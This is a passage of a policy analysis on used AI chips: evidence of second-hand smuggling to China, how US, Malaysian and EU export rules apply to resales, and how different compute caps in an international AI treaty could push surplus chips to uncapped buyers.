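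Neither Epoch AI nor CNAS estimates how many smuggled chips were used. They do estimate which models smugglers moved, which gives some indirect evidence.

Three of Epoch AI's diversion cases involve only A100s. They cover 400, 60 and 6 chips, or 0.3 percent of the roughly 157,000 chips in all the cases. Estimates for the whole market put the A100 share much higher. Epoch AI assumed that A100s made up about 17 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024, and CNAS put the share at about 33 percent, with Hopper chips making up the rest. Given their totals for the year, that is roughly 29,000 and 45,000 A100s, respectively. The gap between these estimates and the 466 chips in the cases suggests either that most A100 smuggling never became a public case or that both models overstate it.

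Smuggled chips then became newer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells and most of the rest were H100s. Its figures imply that the average smuggled chip was equivalent to 0.9 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. Chinese buyers wanted the best chips available, and smugglers could supply them soon after launch.

### Why an old model is not the same as a used chip

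A chip cannot have been in service for longer than its model has existed, but the model's age does not show whether the chip has been used. An A100 may have sat unopened in a dealer's warehouse for years, while a newer H100 that a company resells after six months is used.

The firmest conclusion is that nearly all the Blackwell chips must have been new or almost new, because these chips were so recent in 2025 that almost none could have finished a normal period of service. They make up half of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for that year, or 140,000, which is about 30 percent of its two-year total. The other 70 percent could have been new or used.

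At most about 17 percent of the chips in the known smuggling cases were used. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, or 83 percent, and in both cases the equipment came from its manufacturers. The 17 percent limit applies only to the cases that investigators and journalists found, which probably overrepresent large purchases of new servers.

Court documents and news reports seldom mention whether a chip was new or used. US licensing rules depend mainly on a chip's capabilities and destination, so prosecutors usually don't need to prove its condition.

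### Why small resales are the least visible

A large order for new servers leaves records with the manufacturer and can prompt an inspection. Epoch AI quotes a report that one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The Megaspeed investigation likewise depends on comparing Nvidia's records with what Nvidia's staff could find.

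Used chips can be sold without involving the manufacturer. Because warranties rarely transfer, the new owner has little reason to register the chip. After two or three sales, the first owner may not know where the chip is. A cloud company that sells a few servers to a dealer may not have broken any law, even if the dealer's customer later smuggles them.

Investigators also have little money, so they have good reason to concentrate on the largest schemes. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the US agency responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year to enforce all of them. The Wall Street Journal found that many sellers in China had only dozens of chips a month. The six A100s in Epoch AI's smallest case came from a college student, and few authorities would spend much time on a shipment of that size.

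Epoch AI's detection rate may therefore be too high for used chips. Part of its reasoning is that one arrest can expose a smuggler's earlier shipments, but a person who sells a few chips once has no earlier shipments to expose. The resale estimate avoids some of this problem because it includes Chinese stores' sales of both new and used chips, but it cannot separate the two.

### Direct evidence of a second-hand flow

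Nvidia has acknowledged that used chips could be smuggled. After the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case in December 2025, the company told reporters that sales of older chips on the secondary market faced strict scrutiny. It said that millions of controlled GPUs were in service in businesses, homes and schools, and that it would work with the government and its customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling". It gave no figures on how often such smuggling happens.

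Chinese repair shops are evidence of a large stock of aging chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies specialized in fixing banned Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s, and that one company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 a month. At the annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent estimated from Meta's training run, 500 repairs a month, or 6,000 a year, would imply about 67,000 to 100,000 chips in operation. This estimate is rough, because 500 a month was the company's maximum and older chips may fail more often.

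The repairs do not prove that the chips arrived used. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until the controls of late 2022, and some of the chips in the shops may have been bought before then. H100s only began to ship in volume around the time of the controls, so most of them probably entered China illegally, but owners could have imported them new and worn them out there. The shops matter more because a buyer outside a cap would have less to fear from a used chip without a warranty if independent technicians could repair it.

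Sales of used servers inside China are similarly ambiguous. The five-year-old A100 servers that James priced at up to $82,000 were almost certainly used, so China has a second-hand market. Some of the servers sold there could have circulated within the country for years without being smuggled in again.

Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These chips changed hands after their first sale, as surplus chips would. But a company that buys chips to pass them on is not retiring old equipment, and a lease or sale in Southeast Asia does not establish that the chips reached China.

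Prices suggest that smuggling used chips could now be profitable. The supercomputer listed on eBay in October 2026 was priced at roughly $50,000 for every eight A100s. If the Chinese servers that sold for up to $82,000 also held eight chips each, the difference was as much as $32,000 a server before transport and other costs. Both prices are rough guides at best, because the eBay figure is an asking price and the Chinese figure is a maximum from four months earlier. There is still no publicly documented case of a data center's retired chips moving from their first owner to a user in China.

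## How do export rules treat used AI chips?

US export rules treat a used AI chip like a new one of the same model. A chip that needs a license to go to China when it leaves the factory still needs one after five years in a data center, whoever owns it by then. But the rules require no license for sales inside the United States, and abroad they restrict only certain countries, companies and uses. A retired chip can therefore change hands several times before anyone has to apply for a license.

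### Why age and prior use make no difference

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the general prohibitions of the Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller's duties depend largely on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on the conduct of the people involved. These factors do not include the item's age, condition or number of previous owners. The classification for leading AI chips, 3A090, depends on performance. Servers that contain these chips have related classifications, so a dealer cannot avoid the rules by selling the whole machine.

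An item of US origin also remains subject to the EAR however many times it is resold, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. Factories in Taiwan make most leading AI chips, so a rule based only on US origin would miss most of them. The bureau's *Part 734* therefore includes a "foreign direct product" rule, which covers advanced chips made abroad with certain US technology or in plants that depend on it. The rule applies to every destination, so an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States.

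The owner of a chip subject to the EAR must check whether a license is needed before exporting it from the United States, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or making an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. An owner can therefore make an in-country transfer by putting the chip to a different use, without selling or moving it.

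A second or third owner abroad has the same homework as the original exporter:

- find the chip's classification, which stays the same if the chip is unchanged
- establish the country where the chip will finally be used
- check the buyer against US blacklists and find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters
- find out what the buyer will do with the chip

An export violation can also restrict what later owners may do with a chip. Bureau of Industry and Security rules forbid anyone to buy, store, use, sell or dispose of an item they know was part of a violation. A dealer who learns that a batch of H100s left the United States illegally cannot lawfully resell it like any other stock, but a dealer who has no reason to suspect this faces much less legal risk. Foreign owners who break the rules risk fines and the loss of access to US exports. Losing access matters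 most to companies that expect to buy American goods again, which a broker set up for one deal may not.

### How the thresholds sort old chips

The current thresholds date from October 2023, when the US government published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-center chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

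- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. Without this test, a manufacturer could stay under the 4,800 limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

The lower category, 3A090.b, covers data-center chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92. It also covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

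| Chip (launch year) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

The V100's 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 2,000. That is too low for the range that starts at 2,400, and its performance density is too low for the range that starts at 1,600. An owner can therefore usually sell V100s to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a license. Sales to Russia, Iran, blacklisted companies and military users still need a license, as do sales for use in the largest Chinese supercomputers.

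This is the clearest legal route for retired data-center chips to reach a country that the controls target. At least one large owner, Microsoft, may have had V100s to sell since it stopped renting them out. The computing power is modest, because it takes about eight V100s to match the TPP of one H100.

The A100 exceeds the main limit by only 4 percent and the density limit by about 2 percent. The H100 far exceeds both. Almost all the chips in the used market described earlier are A100s or newer, so they need a license to go to China.

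### What happens as controlled chips grow old

The thresholds do not change when better chips come out. The limit just below the TPP of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2020, is now 13 percent of the B200's TPP of 36,000, and the B200 is no longer the newest chip. The A100 will stay in the strictest category indefinitely unless the government changes the rule.

A fixed threshold helps prevent leakage because a chip above it is still controlled when its owner wants to get rid of it. A relative threshold, such as half the speed of the best chip on sale, would release another batch of old chips for export with every new generation.

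The drawback is that the number of controlled chips keeps growing, and they spread to smaller owners as they age. A dealer exporting one $7,000 A100 needs the same kind of license as a manufacturer exporting a shipment worth millions. Exporters also have a stronger case for raising the threshold as the best chips move further above it. The US government raised its speed limits for exported computers several times in the 1990s as ordinary machines reached them.

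A chip's export status doesn't depend on its age, but it can change when the rules are revised. The original controls of October 2022 applied only to powerful chips with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so A800s already running in data centers outside China came under the same license requirements as A100s.

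### Could a used chip go to China under the January 2026 rule?

The January 2026 rule that moved the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review created a second threshold, well above the first. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips remain in 3A090. The H100 and A100 are also below both limits, but the B200 exceeds them.

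The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does not distinguish between new and used chips, but its conditions suit a manufacturer much better than a dealer in used equipment.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Officials still apply a presumption of denial to re-exports and in-country transfers. A used H100 that could qualify for export from Texas could not qualify from Singapore. However, the conditions do not appear to exclude a chip that its owner brings back to the United States and then exports.

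**Availability and supply.** The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Used H100s and A100s probably meet this condition, since American dealers were selling both. The applicant must also show that the export will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from products for American users. Selling a used chip requires no new factory capacity, but a dealer with a waiting list of American buyers might be unable to show that the export won't delay their orders.

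The combined TPP of all units of a model exported to China must not exceed 50 percent of the combined TPP of the units American customers have received. The applicant has to supply the number of units shipped to American customers, which Nvidia knows but a used-equipment dealer normally would not. The rule also leaves unclear how to count a chip that went first to an American customer and then to China, since it would seem to belong in both totals.

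**Testing.** Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It can test a sample instead of every chip, and it does not have to check for wear. Dealers already test used chips, but their results would not count because the laboratory must have no stake in the sale.

The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, and list any planned remote users from seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Military and intelligence users may not have access.

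A large cloud company could probably meet these conditions with Nvidia's help. A small dealer would struggle to obtain the shipment figures and to recover the cost of the paperwork and testing from the sale of a few servers. The bureau expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, which suggests it had a small number of large sellers in mind. The bureau may still refuse an applicant who meets every condition.

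### What changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 matters more for used chips because it covers equipment already abroad. Its main changes were to add five countries to those that need a license, place restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and formally end the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required a license or license exception to send leading AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and so for most international resales. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a law firm's summary, explains that this decision never covered China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or companies headquartered in them. A license requirement from November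 2023 still applied to those companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this requirement covers them everywhere outside the United States. For example, a seller needs a license to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany.

**License requirement for five more countries.** Sellers now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies to transfers within those countries. A Malaysian company that sells its old H100s to another Malaysian company therefore needs a US license. The seller needs no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must report the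 transaction.

**Limits on renting.** Cloud access was previously outside the rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion that the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it. The bureau now requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 758 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 333 B200s.

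The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network as one system. It does not apply to the kind of recommendation software that online shops and social media companies use. Data centers that were already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

**Later changes of use.** A data center might buy chips to serve European customers and start renting them to a Chinese company three years later. If the amount exceeds the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale, as when someone buys the chips third-hand and rents them out.

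The threshold still allows substantial use. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than twice the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The same chips would need just over a year to match the compute used in the main training stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A Chinese customer could also rent from several unconnected data centers, each below the threshold, and use them separately to run models for its own customers, though it could not easily combine them to train one model.

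### Resale inside the United States

Suppose an American cloud company retires 800 H100s and sells them to a dealer in Ohio, who sells them to a start-up in Texas. Neither sale is an export, so neither needs a license, and neither seller has to report it to the bureau. The same is true if the final buyer is the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the license requirement for such companies applies only outside the United States.

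The main legal limit depends on what the dealer knows. If the dealer knows that the buyer plans to ship the chips to China without a license, even the domestic sale is a violation. Knowledge includes being aware that such a plan is highly likely, and a dealer may not avoid it by deliberately asking no questions. But a dealer who asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies has probably not broken the rules. The straw purchasers in the Hao Global case allegedly took advantage of this.

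If the Texas start-up later sells the chips to a company in Japan, it becomes an exporter. It needs no license as long as the Japanese buyer has no disqualifying owner or use. It would usually have to file an electronic export declaration, which is required for most goods worth more than $2,500. That declaration could be the first official record of the chips since the original sale.

### Resale from Malaysia to another country

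A Malaysian data center now wants to sell the same number of H100s abroad. The answer depends on the destination and on the date:

| Buyer | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian company | No US license | US license |
| Indonesian subsidiary of an American company | No US license | No US license, but a report |
| Indonesian subsidiary of a Chinese company | US license | US license |
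| Japanese company | No US license | No US license |

These answers assume that no buyer is on a blacklist or plans a prohibited use, such as renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. A Japanese buyer that rented all 800 H100s to a Chinese customer would slightly exceed that limit, because their combined TPP is about 12.7 million. Renting out 750 would keep the buyer under it.

The sale to Japan creates no US government record. The chips do not leave from an American port, so nobody files an American export declaration, and the seller does not need to apply for a license. The bureau's rules require companies to keep records of such transactions for five years, but the bureau would see them only if it asked.

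### Resale from a permitted country to China

Suppose the Japanese company uses the H100s for two years and then receives an offer from a company in Shanghai. The sale would be a re-export to China, so it would need a license, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial. The January policy would not help the seller because the chips would ship from Japan. Selling to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Tokyo would also require a license, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

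The Japanese company could instead sell to a local dealer. This sale needs no license if the dealer is not Chinese-owned and shows no sign of having a Chinese customer. The dealer would then have to apply for a license to send the chips on to Shanghai. Each sale in a longer chain works the same way, so the law relies on the last seller before the restricted buyer to apply, and that seller may be the least visible company in the chain.

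If the chips had been V100s, the Japanese company could have sold them directly to an ordinary business in Shanghai without a US license. After a controlled chip reaches China, US rules still require a license to transfer it to a new user there. US officials have little power to enforce that requirement, and Chinese law does not support it.

### What sellers should look for

Because so much depends on what a seller knows, the US government has published advice on what should make one suspicious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in May 2025, lists 11 warning signs. Several fit the used market well:

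- The buyer will not disclose where it or its parent company has its headquarters.
- The delivery or installation address is unknown, or is a home and the order is too large for personal use.
- The recipient is a freight forwarder, mail center or other business that has no obvious need for AI chips.
- The company has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
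- The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the servers.

Other signs are less useful for judging buyers of old chips, such as a customer having received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022 or having sharply increased its purchases afterward. Many legitimate cloud companies started or grew quickly after that date, so these signs would make much of the market look suspicious.

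The guidance also recommends seven checks, including examining the customer's ownership and getting a signed statement about who will use the chips. It recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for AI servers. This cutoff is high compared with the threshold the government adopted 18 months later. Including servers and cooling, 758 H100s would need about 0.9 megawatts and 2,400 A100s about 1.6 megawatts. A data center could therefore break the November rule while using less than a fifth of the power that would prompt extra scrutiny under the earlier guidance.

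For resales, the most relevant recommendation is a form that asks whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock, rent them out or resell them. A customer who plans to resell should name the next buyer and promise to obey the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own buyers. If every seller did this, investigators could trace a chip through several owners. But the guidance describes these steps as best practices, and nobody has to send the forms to the government. The bureau also recommends that sellers get the same kind of statement from domestic customers, which is the only part of the system meant to track a chip through sales inside the United States.

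A seller who ignores the advice still takes some risk, because prosecutors can use an obvious warning sign as evidence that the seller knew, or chose not to know, about a planned diversion. The risk is greater for a company that sells a hundred servers to an unknown freight forwarder than for someone who sells two cards on eBay.

### Rules in Malaysia and the European Union

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or to move them through Malaysia to another country. The ministry acted under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which also requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect someone will misuse.

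The Malaysian rule covers chips that cross the border, so it fills part of the gap in the Japanese example. The seller would not need a US license, but it would need a permit from the Malaysian government, which would then have a record of the sale. The rule does not cover sales between Malaysian companies. Until November 2026, neither government required a license for such a sale unless the buyer had a restricted owner or use. The US government now requires one, but it has to rely on Malaysian companies to apply and on Malaysian officials to help catch those that don't.

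The European Union is more explicit about used equipment than the United States. The general notes to the control list in its 2021 dual-use regulation state that listed goods "include both new and used goods." As in the United States, a chip's performance determines whether it is on the list, regardless of its age.

American and EU export rules differ in how far they still apply as a chip is resold. EU members control listed goods when they leave the EU. A German company can usually sell listed equipment to an Irish one without a license, but the sales documents must state that the goods are subject to control if exported from the EU. The next owner therefore gets a written warning, which may be missing from American domestic sales. Once the goods have left the EU, its law does not generally require a license each time a foreign owner resells them, although the original license can include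 conditions on their use. Later owners outside the EU would mainly face American rules and those of the country where the chip is.

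## Would a compute cap send surplus chips to outsiders?

Under a compute cap, owners would probably sell some surplus chips to uncapped actors if the law allowed it. How many they sold would depend on the cap's design. A unit cap gives owners a strong reason to replace old chips, a capacity cap gives them a weaker one, and a cap on training runs gives them almost none. At recent rates of production, even a large release of old chips would add little to the world's computing power, but it would matter much more if outsiders could no longer buy new chips.

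Few authors have discussed this question directly. The closest discussion is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where Scher and colleagues draft a treaty with one clause on surplus chips and another on sales to non-members. They do not estimate how many chips the treaty would make surplus. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to track the resale of H100s, so that chips already in use could be located under a future agreement.

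The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips a middle tier of countries could buy. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the aim was to leave less spare computing power in circulation that might eventually reach China. Unlike a limit on purchases, which can reduce surplus, a compute cap limits holdings and can therefore create surplus.

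### The same swap under two caps

Suppose a state holds 500,000 A100s and 500,000 H100s. The A100s are worth about 157,500 H100-equivalents, so the total is about 657,500. The state has reached its cap, and its companies want B200s, each worth about 2.27 H100-equivalents, or about seven A100s.

Under a unit cap of one million chips, capped actors can exchange every A100 for a B200. Under a capacity cap of 657,500 H100-equivalents, they can replace all their A100s with only about 69,000 B200s, which have the same total computing power.

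| | Before | After the swap, unit cap | After the swap, capacity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| H100s | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B200s | 0 | 500,000 | 69,000 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 657,500 | 1.64 million | 657,500 |
| Maximum power of the chips | 550 MW | 850 MW | 419 MW |
| A100s released | – | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Computing power released (H100-equivalents) | – | 157,500 | 157,500 |

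Either swap releases 500,000 working A100s. If their owners sell them abroad instead of scrapping them, the world has 157,500 more H100-equivalents, and the state still complies with its cap. Under the capacity cap, the state's holdings are unchanged, but the exported chips and those still in the state together come to 815,000 H100-equivalents, 24 percent more than the cap allows.

The incentive to swap is much stronger under the unit cap, because an A100 uses up as much of the cap as a B200 does. At the rents quoted earlier, replacing an A100 with a B200 would bring in about $32,000 more a year if customers rented the chips around the clock. A new B200 costs roughly $62,500 with its share of a server, so it would pay for itself in about two years, and sooner with the money from selling the A100. The main obstacle is finding another 300 megawatts of electricity.

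The swap adds nothing to the total that the capacity cap counts, but it saves power and space. The chips would need 131 fewer megawatts, worth about $115 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly double that with cooling and other equipment. The owners would also need about 54,000 fewer eight-chip servers.

At the same rents, however, 69,000 B200s would earn only about half as much as 500,000 A100s, a loss of nearly $3 billion a year, and would have less than a third of the memory. A company that rents out chips would therefore do better keeping its A100s. A company that runs its own models at 4-bit precision might still swap, because the B200s could do up to four times as many 4-bit operations per second as the A100s could do 16-bit operations. A cap would change rents, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the incentive.

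A cloud company under a capacity cap would lose less by replacing its H100s than its A100s, because H100s earn about as much per H100-equivalent as B200s do. About 220,000 B200s could replace all 500,000 H100s and save 130 megawatts. That swap would release more than three times as much computing power as replacing the A100s would.

These swaps are all voluntary, but a capacity cap set below a state's holdings would force its companies to retire chips whether or not they bought new ones. In the example, a 20 percent cut would create a surplus of 131,500 H100s or the equivalent 417,000 A100s.

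### A cap on training runs, and a full halt

A cap on training runs would create surplus chips only if owners couldn't find enough other work for them. At 40 percent utilization, about 325 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so a developer with a training cluster of 100,000 H100s would need a new use for nearly all of them.

Running existing models could probably absorb most of this capacity, at least while chips are as scarce as they were in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, counting both training and running models. Much of the rest goes to uses that a cap on large training runs would barely affect, such as choosing what people see on social media.

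The rules that enforce a training cap could also create surplus chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move to a declared, monitored site within 120 days. The limit covers memory as well as speed, so three servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each would exceed it. A university or small company with three such servers might prefer to sell them. It would have reason to sell before the treaty took effect, because sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial afterward. German officials cited a similar reason when they explained to members of parliament why East German weapons should be sold quickly.

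A full halt on the use of AI chips would make every chip surplus. In the example, that is 657,500 H100-equivalents, four times as many as either swap releases. Owners would earn nothing at home from chips they were not allowed to use, so almost any foreign offer would be attractive.

Scher and colleagues do not propose a halt of this kind, but their draft would require owners to power chips down, under continuous checks, if inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing. They also considered destroying existing chips and closing production. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other states time to intervene. They decided the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of AI already in use.

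### What decides how much leaks

A simple formula shows how the main factors combine:

leaked computing power still working after *t* years = S × e × (1 − f)ᵗ

Here S is the surplus in H100-equivalents, e is the share that owners export to uncapped actors, and f is the share of chips that fail each year. The price foreign buyers will pay affects e, because owners compare that price with what they could get at home.

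Without a cap, owners retire few working chips. The Korean news report *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) describes data centers that keep old chips for inference and install new ones alongside them. A binding cap would end that practice, so the cap itself would create most of the surplus.

The example assumes 500,000 A100s, which is a very large number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 in the first quarter of 2022, leaving out most of January. Few states could release more than three times that many. Later rounds could release more computing power, because the next chips to go would be H100s.

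A handful of companies would largely determine what share of surplus chips is exported. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of that computing power belongs partly to outside investors or serves as collateral for loans, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A lender that took a bankrupt borrower's chips would probably have no data center for them and would look for the best price.

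Buyers also need somewhere to run the chips. Running all 500,000 A100s would take about 400 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, and few outsiders could supply that much power quickly. If owners exported only 5 percent of the chips, close to the share of East German tanks that went to Finland and Sweden, leakage would be about 7,900 H100-equivalents.

Governments may allow more exports as chips age. US President Donald Trump has said the United States might let China buy Blackwell chips within two to three years, once a newer generation is out, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

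At annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent, between 98,000 and 116,000 of the 157,500 H100-equivalents would still work after five years. How long they would be worth running is more disputed. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that AI chips have an economic life of only two to three years. Since then, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that customers were paying at least as much for older chips as they had years earlier.

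Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. According to the notes to a related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, chip sales affect a country's AI development only briefly, since chips typically last a few years. Both claims are reasonable for a developer trying to keep up with the leaders, but CoreWeave's customer needs only a chip that does useful work at an acceptable price, and many outsiders would too.

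Recent prices in China show how much the value of old chips depends on access to new ones. In November 2026, Ferreira reported prices of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price (*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). By early December, Shenzhen dealers had sold out, and buyers had to turn to H200s, H100s and even A100s, according to 方. During an earlier shortage in June, James found buyers bidding up A100-generation hardware and adapting gaming chips for AI work.

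### The result beside smuggling and world supply

The next table sets the 157,500 H100-equivalents beside larger flows and stocks, assuming that owners export all the A100s.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | The released A100s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 24% |
| China's total at the end of 2025 | About 2 million | 8% |
| World shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.5 million | 3.5% |
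| World total sold by the end of 2025 | About 20 million | 0.8% |

The smuggling figure and the world total come from Epoch AI, and about 16 million H100-equivalents of the world total were probably in operation. The total for China follows from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggling supplied about a third of the country's computing power. Across the 90 percent interval for smuggling, the A100s would equal between 10 and 54 percent of the smuggled total. The shipment figure comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that covers five chip suppliers. At that quarter's pace, the suppliers took a little over three days to ship as much computing power as all 500,000 A100s provide.

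If the state also replaced its H100s, it would release a total of 657,500 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### How well the comparison with weapons holds

Chips go out of date much faster than tanks. The CFE Treaty's list of tanks included one from the Second World War, while the B200 has seven times the TPP of the A100, which came out in 2020. The effect of a single release would fade within years. But the treaty required only one round of reductions, whereas a unit cap would encourage owners to retire more chips with each new generation.

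Private ownership makes surplus chips more likely to go to outsiders. NATO governments chose who received their tanks for military and political reasons, while a company would normally sell its chips to the highest bidder the law allowed.

The largest difference is still that the recipients of NATO's tanks had ceilings of their own, while an uncapped buyer of A100s could add the whole purchase to its total.

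Buyers may be less interested in old chips than in old tanks. Surplus tanks were very cheap, whereas used A100s cost about as much as new chips per unit of 16-bit speed. As long as outsiders can order new chips, they have little reason to buy used A100s unless the price falls a lot. A sudden offer of 500,000 might well lower the price, since the supercomputer for sale on eBay had only 9,600.

Finally, a customer abroad can use a chip without taking possession of it, which is not true of a tank. An outsider that can rent chips cheaply has less need to buy them, so restrictions on renting could push customers toward buying, including buying smuggled chips. Events in late 2026 offer some support for this. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia had set a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips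 abroad. The US rule on remote access took effect later that month.

Between mid-November and early December, rents for B300s inside China rose almost 10 percent, according to 方, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The contrast suggests that Chinese customers had lost access to chips elsewhere. But Chinese dealers ran out of new servers at about the same time, so the new limits on renting were probably not the only cause.

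The comparison is more useful for understanding owners' incentives than for estimating the size of the effect. In both cases, a limit that ignores quality encourages owners to keep their best equipment and dispose of the rest. How much outsiders gain depends on factors that cannot be learned from the treaty's history, mainly the supply of new chips and the cost of renting them.

### Are old chips too few and too weak to matter?

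The argument for ignoring the surplus is that new supply is growing quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in another year, as it did in 2025, the 500,000 A100s would fall from 0.8 percent of the total to less than 0.3 percent. Their owners would also pay more for electricity than competitors with newer chips. On this view, an outsider that can buy B200s gains almost nothing from used A100s, and governments would do better to concentrate on sales of new chips.

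Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. They therefore reject a similar argument, that nobody needs to track down old chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them. Even if the world's stock grew tenfold, 500,000 A100s could still in principle do about as much computation in 90 days as it took to train Grok 4, though a single buyer would need to acquire all of them, along with complete servers and a fast network.

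Better training methods would make the same chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a fleet losing 9 percent of its chips a year could still do the equivalent of 2.7 times as much training each year as the year before. Their treaty would restrict the research behind these gains, but it would not bind outsiders.

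The two positions differ because they concern different dangers. An outsider trying to overtake the leading developers needs a large share of the world's computing power, which old chips will not provide. The world's total doesn't matter if the outsider is only trying to reach some fixed level of dangerous ability. Old chips are therefore a bigger problem for a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching such a level than for one meant to preserve a balance between rivals.

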